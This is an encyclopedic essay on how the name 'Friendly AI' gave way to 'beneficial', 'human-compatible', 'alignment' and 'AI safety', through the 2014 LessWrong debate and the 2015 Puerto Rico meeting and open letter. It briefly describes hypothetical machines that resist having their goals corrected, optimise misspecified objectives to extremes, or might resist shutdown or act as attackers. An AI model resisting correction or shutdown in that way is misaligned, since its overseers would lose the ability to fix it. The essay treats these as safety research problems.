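# "Beneficial AI" and "human-compatible AI" as replacements for the name "Friendly AI"

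## What "Friendly AI" meant, and who needed another name

"Friendly AI" is a name for very capable artificial intelligence designed to have good effects on humanity, and for the study of how to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher working outside universities, coined it around 2000, and for more than a decade it was the most established name for the problem among the few people who worked on it. Between 2014 and 2017, other names replaced it in public. The Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, wrote of "robust and beneficial" AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote of "provably beneficial" and then "human-compatible" AI. Yudkowsky, the institute and Russell had roughly the same worry but were addressing different audiences.

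### A design goal with a capital F

The name "Friendly AI" is a little older than the document that made it known, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). In an April 2001 mailing-list message, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky reminded readers that the previous September he had put aside a paper on coding a "transhuman" AI to write a small subpaper called "Friendly AI". The subpaper had since grown to more than twice the length of the rest of the parent paper. By June it had become that document, which was nearly as long as a book.

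There Yudkowsky applied the term "Friendly AI" to "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and by systems far beyond that point. Because the definition covers those more advanced systems, he ruled out safeguards that work only while the machine is unintelligent or misinformed, since they will fail once it improves. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the machine by force. In a short web introduction, KurzweilAI's *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), he contrasted this approach with fiction, where people impose obedience on a machine whose nature resists it. He asked how to build that nature in the first place, and wrote that "you've already lost" if the AI ever stops wanting to be Friendly.

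The capital F marks "Friendly" as a term of art. A Friendly AI need not be warm, chatty or even conscious, and a charming AI could still be "unFriendly". In the glossary to *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky explained that he wanted an umbrella term for any design whose outward behaviour a person would call friendly, without suggesting any particular internal solution, such as copying the human instinct for friendship.

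The same glossary entry also gives a narrower sense, in which a Friendly AI is one with the specific architecture that Yudkowsky's document describes. From the start, the name could therefore mean either a goal that anyone might share or Yudkowsky's plan for reaching it. The plan became more ambitious with his *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed that the machine should act on what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together", to the extent that their wishes then agreed. An academic could accept that advanced AI ought to do good without accepting any of this, but the name "Friendly AI" did not clearly distinguish the two positions.

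The KurzweilAI introduction defines a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, "beneficial to humans and humanity". The word "beneficial" had been in that definition for fourteen years when it replaced "Friendly" in 2015, so the change of name did not state the goal in a new way.

### A machine that does what it was told

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives the example of a system that engineers train to make humans smile. While the system is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, and everyone is satisfied. A far more capable system might end up tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces, because its objective includes smiles but not happiness. It would be pursuing a slightly wrong objective extremely well, without any malfunction or ill will toward people.

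In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) made the general point that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables but the objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. This can happen when the variables compete for a resource. Suppose a machine divides a fixed stock *R* of matter and energy among *n* uses, so that *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ = *R*, and its score rises with *x*₁ alone. Its best plan is to set *x*₁ = *R* and everything else to zero, because any unit left in another use is missing from *x*₁. If *x*₂ is farmland, losing it does not lower the score. Russell likened this to King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

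A clever enough machine might realise what people had meant, but it would also need a reason to care. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defended a version of the "orthogonality thesis", the claim that an agent's final goals and its level of intelligence are independent. If that is right, extra intelligence makes the machine better at producing smiley faces without changing its goal of producing them.

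Correcting the mistake afterwards may not work either. In the KurzweilAI piece, Yudkowsky describes a machine with an absolute goal of painting cars green, in a factory that decides to switch to red. The machine predicts that with a new goal it would paint fewer cars green. Judged by its current goal, that is a worse outcome, so it resists the change. Yudkowsky proposed that the machine treat its goals as probable rather than certain, and as something it had learned from people who might have misspoken, so that it would take a correction as information. Russell later built a mathematical model around a similar kind of uncertainty.

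In an essay for the website Edge, Russell observed that AI had followed operations research, statistics and even economics in taking the objective as given from outside. When the results were bad, researchers could blame the objective rather than the AI. Choosing the right objective was therefore nobody's job in particular, which may partly explain why a term from outside the universities had so little competition for so long.

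### Who was speaking, and to whom

Yudkowsky's organisation was the smallest and oddest of the parties. He founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first to speed up AI, and turned to the risks as he came to believe in them. In 2011 its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. It sold its name at the end of 2012 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) the next month. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIRI lists its activities as research, education and conferences, and declines to forecast when advanced AI will arrive. It relied on donations, mostly from technology enthusiasts. In 2013 it shifted from strategy to technical work, and from then on it needed mathematicians as well as donors. MIRI's leaders still called that work "Friendly AI research" when they explained it to the grant-maker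 Holden Karnofsky in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013).

MIRI had a poor reputation among AI researchers, and Yudkowsky knew how his subject sounded to them. In a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he remarked that openly discussing even human-level AI took some daring in the AI field, given how such discussions had gone before. Talking about Friendly AI went further, because it meant discussing both machines beyond the human level and precautions against them.

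The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) worked on many of the same questions from a safer position, as part of Oxford's Martin School and philosophy department. Its director was the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its researchers wrote for academic journals and university presses, and their readers were philosophers, policy people and the educated public. FHI and MIRI were close. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014), a journal article Bostrom wrote with Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, used the old name in its title.

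Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) with several others in 2014 to reduce risks to humanity's existence. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk sat on its scientific advisory board, so it could easily get attention. But it needed the cooperation of AI researchers in universities and companies, few of whom had any reason to care about a dispute over terms on a rationalist website.

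Russell already had those researchers' attention. He and Peter Norvig had written the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, whose 2009 edition mentions Friendly AI. A review of his later book *Human Compatible* shows how much his standing mattered. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) describes the book as valuable partly as an "artifact", proof that top scientists now thought the subject worth writing about. Bostrom's book had filled that role before, but Bostrom was a philosopher.

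### The quarrel of 2014

That earlier book was *Superintelligence* (2014), in which Bostrom asked what would happen once machines surpassed people in general intelligence and how to keep them from acting against their makers' interests. He called the second question the "control problem". In the same year, Musk and Hawking began to warn about AI in public, and the press eagerly covered their warnings. In the prompt for their 2015 essay collection, the editors of Edge wrote that Hawking's remark that full artificial intelligence could end the human race had made "international headlines". MIRI reprinted the prompt in *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015).

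Lanier (2014) soon replied to Hawking and Musk in *The Myth Of AI*. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who had worked on face recognition, objected to the mythology around AI, which in his view "adds a layer of religious thinking" to what should be a technical field. He had no objection to the techniques themselves. He also complained that every few years people promise too much for AI, and then disappointment follows, funding shrinks, start-ups fail and careers end. Researchers call these periods AI winters. Anyone who had been through one could see talk of world-ending machines as the same hype, applied to AI's dangers instead of its benefits.

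*Is AI a Myth* (Utopia or Dystopia, 2014) places Lanier among several prominent thinkers who pushed back within a few months, including the philosopher John Searle, a famous sceptic of the 1980s. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, felt that one-sided coverage of the alleged risks was casting doubt on the whole field. In *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), Muehlhauser replied for MIRI that the warnings seemed to draw heavily on *Superintelligence*, which some of the critics had probably not had time to read. He was probably right, but this reply was unlikely to persuade anyone.

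Russell's *Of myths and moonshine*, a contribution to the same exchange, was more conciliatory. He granted that many arguments had been unconvincing, especially those about machines that spontaneously become conscious and evil, but said that the critics were answering these while ignoring better ones. He was still replying to fellow experts in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. Anyone who wanted AI researchers' help at the end of 2014 had to raise a danger with people who felt accused of causing it.

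### What a name does, and how to tell why people change it

People hear a field's name before they hear its arguments. A foundation officer who sees the name on an application guesses whether the money would go to engineers or campaigners. A student wonders whether a thesis on the subject would lead to a job, and an official wonders whether a minister would take it seriously. Colleagues in neighbouring fields use the name to work out who is behind the research and to decide whether they want to be associated with them.

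*The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, used the name for a group of theorists, "as they call themselves", and judged their writings to be far from the realities of programming. One contributor to the discussion under Muehlhauser's *Some alternatives to "Friendly AI"* (2014) talked to parts of the British government about advanced AI and said he could not use the term in those conversations. Names also become less useful over time. Nate Soares of MIRI, in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* (2022), preferred "alignment" to "safety" because people took "safety" to mean building something harmless and useless, and he already suspected that he would soon need another word. These are anecdotes from interested parties, so they are better evidence of what people believed about a name's effects than of the effects themselves.

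Why people dropped "Friendly", though, depends on what they believed, and the best evidence of that is what they wrote at the time. In his 2001 glossary, for example, Yudkowsky explained why he chose a word. Such a statement is evidence only of its author's beliefs, and in a public argument the author may give the reasons most likely to persuade and leave out embarrassing ones.

Later recollections are weaker evidence. By 2014 Muehlhauser, who ran the institute where the term originated, was not sure whether Yudkowsky or Bostrom had picked it. People's later views also affect how they remember the past. Most recollections about names can't be checked against earlier writing, but Yudkowsky's account in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* can. He recalled that when he first acknowledged Friendly AI as a consideration, he did not emotionally believe in the possibility of failure. This fits his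 KurzweilAI piece, where he had called the effort of making an AI Friendly small relative to the effort of making an AI at all.

Another kind of evidence is patterns of use, meaning who wrote which words, in what year, and for which readers. This evidence is plentiful, depends little on memory, and can date a change to within months, but it is a poor guide to motive. A reader who had only Muehlhauser's journal article with Bostrom would think he was content with "Friendly AI", when in that same year he was publicly looking for a replacement. This limitation matters most for FLI and Russell, because nearly all the direct statements about why "Friendly" needed replacing come from people around MIRI and FHI. FLI and Russell left a long record of the names they preferred but said very little about why they passed over the old one, so any account of their reasons is largely inference.

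## The 2014 debate over what to call the problem

In 2014 Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI, posted *Some alternatives to "Friendly AI"* on his blog and on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in rationality and AI. He began by asking what MIRI's research programme studied, and he had no name for it that he liked. He granted that "Friendly AI" had some advantages, but he feared that people would imagine MIRI was trying to build C-3PO, the talking robot from *Star Wars*. He also thought the name "a bit whimsical for a serious research program".

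### Muehlhauser's candidates

Most of Muehlhauser's candidates used the abbreviation AGI, for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can. He liked "safe AGI" and "AGI safety" because outsiders could guess what they meant. He added that people like being safe, and that governments like saying they fund efforts to keep the public safe. A friend had warned him that AI researchers might take these terms as an accusation that everyone else in the field was working on unsafe AI. Muehlhauser had never encountered that reaction, and he pointed out that researchers already discussed "safe reinforcement learning" and software safety without annoying their colleagues.

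He was more worried that people would call the project impossible. A sceptic could say that nobody will ever guarantee the safety of a machine that is smarter than people, acts anywhere in the world and invents its own technology. Muehlhauser replied that many things had looked impossible until people worked on them for a long time. He also doubted that the whole world would promise never to build AGI, so he wanted to give safety "a solid try for a few decades". He admitted that this was probably not very reassuring.

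Another candidate, "high-assurance AGI", came from software engineering. Engineers call a system high-assurance when they build it from the ground up to provide unusually strong guarantees, because lives or billions of dollars depend on it. Autopilots and Mars rover software are examples. Muehlhauser thought this was a good analogy for MIRI's work, but he expected nobody to believe it. Engineers could never be as sure of an AGI as they are of the limited software that controls European trains, and he thought the phrase sounded a bit like "Totally safe all-powerful demon lord."

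Muehlhauser took the term "AGI control" from Bostrom. It was more credible because it made people think of containment, and locking a machine up sounds more feasible than building one that is safe even when free to act. He doubted that containment would work in the end, but he did not mind if newcomers found that out later. The drawback was that the term might make some people think of slavery. He would then have to explain how he could favour controlling AGI while believing that conscious machines have moral value.

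"Ethical AGI" sounded too philosophical to him, and he thought many people regarded philosophy as confused and unproductive. The name also seemed to presuppose moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion. And it gave the impression that most of the work was choosing the machine's goal, which he thought was false.

That left "beneficial AGI". He preferred it to "ethical AGI", but he thought that "beneficial", "ethical" and "Friendly" all sounded less like mathematics and engineering than like the output of an "enclave of crank researchers" who write at length, without any mathematics, about how nice and trustworthy a machine ought to be. He had searched more openly than anyone else for a replacement for "Friendly", and had already criticized "beneficial" when FLI chose it for its open letter a few months later.

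Muehlhauser settled on "AGI safety" as his "least-disliked" term and wished for something better. He imagined nearly all the reactions in the post. He compared only one of them, that AI researchers would take offense, with his own experience, which contradicted it. The post is therefore good evidence of what MIRI's director feared about each name, but weak evidence of how outsiders would have reacted.

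One reader found a 2009 email thread from the Singularity Institute, MIRI's name at the time, in which people had already proposed "safely scalable", "humane", "benevolent" and "moral" AI. Others suggested names including "stable AI", "benign AGI" and "humanist AGI". One list included "Human Compatible AGI", about two years before Russell gave his Berkeley centre almost the same name. There is no sign that Russell saw the list, and he could easily have thought of the phrase independently.

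### The argument about "control"

People around MIRI had already argued about the word "control" while Bostrom's book was still in draft, in the comments under *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, a LessWrong post that questioned the institute's optimism about its chances. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and regular contributor, noticed that Carl Shulman, a research fellow at MIRI, and Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist, had started to write about "AI control problems". He wanted to discuss the phrase before it spread.

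Wei Dai argued that an AI under a person's perfect control could still be extremely dangerous, because most people are neither very altruistic nor very rational. He also objected that engineers speak of control problems in areas such as aircraft flight, so the name "AI control" made this problem sound like one they could solve in steps. He thought the hardest part was philosophy, and feared that the name would lead people to underestimate the difficulty or expect more money and staff to speed up the solution.

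Shulman replied that Bostrom used the term "control" in his book, and that it was convenient for separating the particular problem AI adds from one humanity would have even without AI, that of not knowing what to do with its society in the long run. Another reader thought this separation was a mistake, arguing that not knowing where society should go is fairly tolerable until some change threatens to lock in one particular answer.

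Shulman granted that "control" was ambiguous and promised to mention it to Bostrom. His only stated objection to the old name was that "Friendliness just sounds silly." He also used "safe", but noted that people can make an AI safe simply by limiting what it can do, and that the word leaves out the wish to "realize the benefits".

Wei Dai suggested "human-optimal AI" and "normative AI" instead. He had earlier suggested "optimal AI" to Muehlhauser, who did not like it. Wei Dai said it would be useful to know which names Yudkowsky had considered and rejected before settling on "Friendly AI".

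### Yudkowsky's defence of "Friendly"

Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked with Bostrom's institute at Oxford, was apparently the person who could not use "Friendly AI" with British officials, though Muehlhauser's answer gives only the name Toby. In the comments on *Some alternatives to "Friendly AI"*, Ord called the name "something of an albatross around our necks", because it "can't be taken seriously by people who take themselves seriously". He did not blame anyone. As far as he remembered, nobody had chosen the term to win over academics or policymakers, so he was not surprised that another might work better on them. He thought MIRI and FHI should change the name and still had time to do so.

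Yudkowsky disliked Muehlhauser's preferred term, "safe AI", more than he liked his own, "Friendly AI". His first complaint was that "safe AI" would make people mistakenly imagine machines that are dangerous for some mysterious reason, and a researcher who makes them harmless by installing a conscience or the First Law of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's stories. Yudkowsky thought most possible self-improving machines would be indifferent to people and would use the matter people are made of for something else. He thought that patching a few bad behaviours would not remove this danger, and that one would have to design a machine from the start around something very close to what people value, or would value on reflection.

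He also argued that earlier disputes had linked the word "safe" with opponents of technology. His example was a campaign for "safe nuclear power plants, instead of the nuclear plants we have now". Opponents of nuclear power would not believe that any new valve made a plant safe. Supporters would know that no plant is perfectly safe, and would suspect that the campaigner only wanted to make good existing plants sound unsafe. He said that most of MIRI's supporters were technology enthusiasts who had watched this happen with nuclear power, genetically modified food and drug regulation, and that to them "safety" meant "You must spend infinite money on infinitesimal risks." Many people already thought that MIRI reasoned this way, although he had rejected that argument whenever he could.

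He argued for "Friendly AI" much more briefly. The term was there "to just not sound like anything, more or less", and he thought any technical-sounding replacement should have the same quality, perhaps by coming from Greek or Latin. Failing that, he preferred "high-assurance AI", which at least suggested building things from scratch to support certain guarantees.

This is hard to reconcile with his 2001 glossary, which shows that he picked the word for its everyday meaning. In his 2008 chapter he explained that he capitalised it to avoid confusion with the intuitive sense, which would have been pointless if the word did not sound like anything. Other people in the thread did hear a meaning in it. One wrote that the term confuses people, who expect either a machine that will be their friend or one that does as it is told. Another thought that by 2014 it sounded like a companion robot, a product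 that hardly existed when Yudkowsky coined the term. The same reader liked the idea of a classical root and suggested "Certus-AI", from the Latin for "dependable", though somebody pointed out that this was uncomfortably close to "certifiable".

Muehlhauser answered the complaint about "safe" by distinguishing "AGI safety" from "safe AGI". Yudkowsky had said that Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, would never support an initiative called "safe computing". Muehlhauser replied that Schneier happily works in a field called "computer security", and that nobody takes that name to mean perfect security. "AGI safety" could likewise mean the search for a reasonable degree of safety, whereas "safe AGI" seemed to imply a finished product.

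He took Yudkowsky's point about patching more seriously, though he considered it a small concern. He argued that engineers also build other safety-critical systems from the ground up, because almost any design they might think of will misbehave in some situation. Most computer scientists do not know this, so someone would have to explain it to them whatever the field was called. People could start the conversation with the term "AGI safety" and explain this afterwards.

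Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser disagreed mainly about whom the name had to please. Yudkowsky was thinking of the technology enthusiasts who funded MIRI. Muehlhauser thought a shortage of brilliant researchers was holding the institute back, and that money would follow if it could attract them. In his view, researchers were hard to attract with "a whimsical home-brewed term", especially when they also noticed MIRI's arrogant tone and its apparent ignorance of related work. He also cared about policymakers, and remarked that Yudkowsky cared less about them. If Muehlhauser was right about the tone and the ignorance, a new name could have solved only part of the recruiting problem, though there is no way to tell how much of it.

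A reader also set up a poll. Ord saw a front runner, apparently "AGI safety". Muehlhauser took the result as a bad sign for "Friendly AI" because he expected LessWrong readers to like that name more than anyone else would, though he had already warned that they were not his intended audience. Another reader suggested that people were voting for the name they thought would work best on outsiders. If so, the votes were mostly guesses about how outsiders would react, like Muehlhauser's own.

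### How "alignment" arrived

Nobody in that discussion proposed "alignment", the word MIRI soon adopted. Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, later recalled that Russell suggested it to the institute in 2014. MIRI's drafts still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October but had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. Bensinger's recollection is the only source linking the change to Russell, but it is plausible because Russell was himself writing about "aligned" machines that November, in his essay for Edge.

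The old name stayed in use a little longer. When LessWrong readers discussed *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a commenter defending the institute's approach called the work "FAI research". LessWrong's reference page, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, now carries a notice that "AI alignment" replaced the older term from around 2015. The page also describes the new term as "the subject of much debate".

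Russell used the phrase "value alignment" for one central task, making a machine's preferences match those of people, or perhaps the preferences people would have after reflection. MIRI extended "alignment" to the whole field, including disputes about how fast an AI might gain abilities. The metaphor is about direction, because someone who has built a powerful AI, like someone who has built a rocket, still has to point it somewhere. Unlike "Friendly", the word does not suggest that the machine is sociable.

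Christiano adopted "alignment" later. He had used Bostrom's term, "control", until Bensinger started an email thread among about a dozen people who often used the newer term. Bensinger proposed that they treat "alignment" as a synonym for Bostrom's control problem. Christiano had no strong feelings about terminology and went along with the others, though he thought Yudkowsky's broader use of the word was much less useful. Christiano used it narrowly, to mean that an AI is trying to do what its operator wants. In a discussion of *Don't call it AI alignment*, one participant defended the term but conceded that it can be confused with both Russell's "value alignment" and Christiano's "intent alignment". "Friendly AI" had been confusing in the same way, because it could mean either a broad goal or one person's version of it.

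"Alignment" had roughly the advantages Yudkowsky had asked for, in that it sounded technical and suggested nothing to most people. Years later, *Branding* criticised the term for this, saying that people nod and smile when they hear "safety" but have no idea what "AI alignment" means when they first hear it. Muehlhauser would probably have considered that a serious fault in 2014, though it may not have mattered much to a mathematician who might join MIRI.

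His own favourite also caught on. According to *Alignment and safety, part one*, a retrospective by a researcher who worries about human extinction from AI, people adopted "AI safety" around 2015. The researcher sees this as an effort to make the subject respectable by widening it to include problems like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. The companion piece, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, says that people invented "alignment" for the hard technical part, which is making an AI that people can safely delegate to and trust not to act against them. These are recollections by someone with a stake in the dispute, but they would explain why two replacements caught on at about the same time, since a term that also covered work on cars did not single out the problem that worried MIRI.

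### Testing "beneficial" against the same objections

Some of the objections to "Friendly" were about tone. Shulman found the word silly and Muehlhauser found it whimsical. Muehlhauser also disliked the tone of "beneficial", which he thought sounded earnest and vague, like the language of people who have no mathematics. A small institute with few academic credentials might well have sounded like cranks if it had used "beneficial AGI", while Russell, a Berkeley professor who had co-written the standard AI textbook, could use the phrase with much less risk. That may be why a word that Muehlhauser rejected for MIRI worked for others, though neither Russell nor FLI is known to have given this as a reason.

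Other objections concerned misunderstanding. Despite the capital F, people took a Friendly AI to be a companion or a servant. When the Singularity Institute was looking for a new name, some of its readers advised against including "Friendly", partly because outsiders might think of androids built to be people's friends, or of research on therapy. "Beneficial" avoids this because it describes an AI's effects rather than its manners. But it can be misunderstood in another way, because it also applies to spam filters and programs that read X-rays. Under Muehlhauser's post, one reader objected that "safe AGI" seemed to cover machines that are unfriendly but too stupid to be dangerous. "Beneficial" has the same weakness, since a weak machine can do a great deal of good and become dangerous only when it is more capable.

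Some people who disliked Yudkowsky's plan also took the name "Friendly AI" to mean that plan. *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"*, a LessWrong post from before Muehlhauser and Bostrom's article appeared, prompted one reader to collect examples. In 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described Friendly AI as "one particular approach" to giving machines morality, and presented his own ideas as an alternative with roughly the same goal. In 2011 Mark Waser attacked "Friendly AI" partly because it depended on an undiscovered method of calculating humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004. Both men wanted machines that would treat people well, but had placed themselves outside the field named for that goal. "Beneficial" had no such history in 2014, so Goertzel could have said he was working on beneficial AI without endorsing any of Yudkowsky's ideas.

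Ord objected that he could not use the name with officials. This is the best-supported of the complaints, because he was having those conversations, but it is still one man's judgement. It probably does not count against "beneficial". Muehlhauser had observed that governments like to announce spending on safety, and they like to announce spending on public benefit at least as much. But nobody in the discussion reported having tried the word on an official.

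The LessWrong post on "Friendly AI" complained that even supporters defined the term in different ways, an objection that counts more heavily against "beneficial". A paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom defined Friendly AI as AI "designed to be of low risk". Another by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon required "a stable, desirable utility function", meaning a fixed and acceptable way of scoring outcomes. A machine that only answers questions from inside a sealed box might meet the first definition but not the second. The post warned that writers could slip from a broad definition to a narrow one, and so appear to have argued for a particular design when they had only argued for a good outcome.

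One commenter went further and wrote that the name was meant to get people to agree "that it's a good thing before they know what it means". Another replied that a programmer can want an efficient way to sort a list before anyone has found one, and can sensibly name it by what it should do. This is a fair defence of naming a goal before anyone knows how to reach it, but it does not remove the worry about slipping between definitions. That worry applies more strongly to "beneficial", which, unlike "Friendly", has no capital letter to show readers that it has a special meaning. Hardly anyone opposes beneficial AI, but people who favour it may want quite different things.

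That breadth could be useful to an organisation that needed signatures from people who disagreed about superintelligence. "Beneficial" also avoided the two main complaints about "safe". Technology enthusiasts did not associate it with campaigns against nuclear power, and it included the benefits that Shulman thought "safe" left out. Muehlhauser did not weigh either advantage in his post, and nobody who replied raised them in the word's favour.

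## The 2015 Puerto Rico meeting and the "robust and beneficial" letter

In January 2015 FLI held a private meeting on the future of AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico, and within days published an open letter calling for research on "robust and beneficial" AI. FLI wanted the support of the leaders of AI laboratories and scientific societies. Some of them had looked into the long-term risks six years earlier and mostly concluded that the public worried too much.

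### The AAAI panel, and what changed after it

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel of leading computer scientists to consider how their work might affect society. The co-chairs, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University, summarised its interim findings in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). One subgroup studied popular fears about the distant future, another nearer problems such as privacy and criminal uses of AI, and a third ethics and law. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed recombinant DNA in 1975. The co-chairs liked the symbolism but thought the situations very different, because the biologists had needed to act urgently, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" at a pace its own researchers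 found somewhat disappointing.

The panel was sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers would design computers more intelligent than themselves, and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The first subgroup suggested telling outsiders how unlikely such outcomes were. But it saw value in more research on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do.

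FLI's letter cited the panel as a precedent, as did the longer document that went with it, a list of research topics by Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of Oxford's FHI. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, described their work as "a natural continuation" of the panel's and similar efforts. They quoted the panel selectively, keeping its scepticism about an intelligence explosion but putting an ellipsis where Horvitz and Selman had gone on to report scepticism about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". They adopted the panel's support for more research but left out its advice to reassure the public.

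The slides from Selman's talk in San Juan help explain why he was willing to join in. In *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled that the warnings in 2009 had come from outside AI and had seemed "too alarmist". Five years later, he thought, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years. Researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods that assumed a machine would be given information about its surroundings, and machine perception could now provide it.

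Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge and took part in the meeting, gave a similar explanation in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He wrote that rapid progress in image recognition, speech recognition and self-driving cars had made effects on society that once seemed far away "suddenly seem pressing". If he and Selman were right, AI researchers had become easier to persuade before FLI offered them a new name, so the letter's success can't be credited entirely to the word "beneficial".

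### Four days in San Juan

FLI called the meeting "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", which left open what to call the problem. The eleven-member planning committee included Russell and Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and the three founders of DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought the year before. Horvitz, Selman, and Francesca Rossi, president of the main international AI conference, were also members. The committee had nobody from MIRI or FHI, and its only members from outside AI were the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and Tegmark.

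The Future of Life Institute's page *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the program. On Saturday 3 January, four speakers introduced the main subjects, which were law, economics, the path to human-level AI, and the long-term future. An economics session followed on how to gain wealth from AI without harming workers. On Sunday morning, the speakers discussed how and when people might build human-level AI. The organisers asked them to leave ethics and the question of whether machines would have goals until the afternoon. Monday was for law and ethics, including who should pay when a self-driving car kills somebody. On both full days, participants had two hours free after lunch for talks on the beach.

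Superintelligence was therefore the subject of one of the four sessions, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", on Sunday afternoon. Among other questions for that session, the organisers asked whether "friendly AI" was possible, feasible or likely to happen. The phrase appears nowhere else in the program. They wrote it in quotation marks and without Yudkowsky's capital F, so they may have doubted the idea, or may only have been borrowing someone else's term. Yudkowsky was on the session's panel, with Shane Legg of DeepMind, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The speakers were Bostrom, Selman, Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who had helped to pay for the meeting.

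The name "Friendly AI" still appeared at the meeting. Selman told the session that AI researchers would find it more promising to agree on safeguards than to restrict research, and one of his slides had the line "Friendly AI by design (Russell)". He meant measures such as provable limits on a system's behaviour, or a separate program that monitors it. It is unclear whether Russell had used those words. *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, Russell's own slides, contains the proposal "Provably* beneficial* AI" (asterisks in the original) with the comment "Yes, but how?"

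In *The Road Ahead*, Bostrom used yet another set of terms, describing the work as "control" and "safety" and its purpose as "benefit". He asked for progress on the "control problem" and for more trust between AI developers and the "AI safety community", which he wanted to train experts whom companies could hire. He also proposed a principle that people should develop superintelligence only "for the benefit of all of humanity".

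The participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) are just as varied. They describe the work of two MIRI researchers, Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, as "Friendly AI", but say that their colleague Nate Soares studies how to align "smarter-than-human systems with human interests". The ethicist Wendell Wallach's biography lists "friendly AI" as one of several names for a single field, alongside "machine ethics", "machine morality" and "computational morality". Yudkowsky is unlikely to have agreed, since he was not mainly concerned with teaching ethics to the machines of the day. But the entry suggests that some academics knew the term and considered it a kind of machine ethics.

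FLI kept journalists out of the meeting and promised in its notice, *AI conference* (2015), not to share anyone's talk or remarks without permission. This may have helped researchers from competing companies speak candidly. It also means that the public evidence is largely slides and schedules, and there is no known account of a discussion there about what to call the problem.

### What "robust" and "beneficial" meant

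The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave the letter and the research paper the same title, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The letter is only a few paragraphs long. It begins with the field's successes and its promise, including a possible end to disease and poverty. It then notes that AI research had mostly concerned techniques that were "neutral with respect to purpose", and recommends more work on making increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", adding that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." The letter does not mention superintelligence, human extinction or risk, and its strongest word for anything that might go wrong is "pitfalls".

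Russell and his co-authors defined the phrase more fully in the paper. They wanted AI to benefit society, and to be robust "in the sense that the benefits are guaranteed". So "beneficial" refers to a system's effects, and "robust" to how far people can count on those benefits. A medical program that helps most patients but occasionally recommends a fatal dose might be beneficial on average but not robust. Engineers often use "robust" for a system that keeps working when conditions change. In that sense, a dependable weapon in a criminal's hands could be robust, but it would not meet the paper's definition because society would have no benefit to rely on.

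The gloss about doing "what we want" is less clear, because the letter does not define "we". A company's system could do exactly what the company wants and harm everyone else. Wei Dai had made a similar objection to the word "control". Russell had evidently noticed the problem too. His San Juan slides put asterisks on "we" and "really" in the phrase "what we* really* want", and warned that a "nefarious subgroup" might align a machine's goals with its own, but the letter included neither qualification.

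### Four headings, used twice

The paper has one part on short-term research and one on long-term research. The short-term part first covers economics, law and ethics, including unemployment, privacy, autonomous weapons and liability for accidents. It then covers computer science under the headings of verification, validity, security and control. The long-term part uses the same four headings for AI that might surpass people at most mental tasks.

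| Heading | Question | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Proving that a self-driving car's software obeys formal rules | Proving things about a system that repeatedly rewrites itself |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? | Stating a household robot's task correctly | Getting a machine to learn values that are too complex to write down |
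| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? | Removing software flaws that attackers exploit | Containing a system that might itself be the attacker |
| Control | If I built it wrong, can I fix it? | Passing control between a car and its driver | Building a system that does not resist being switched off |

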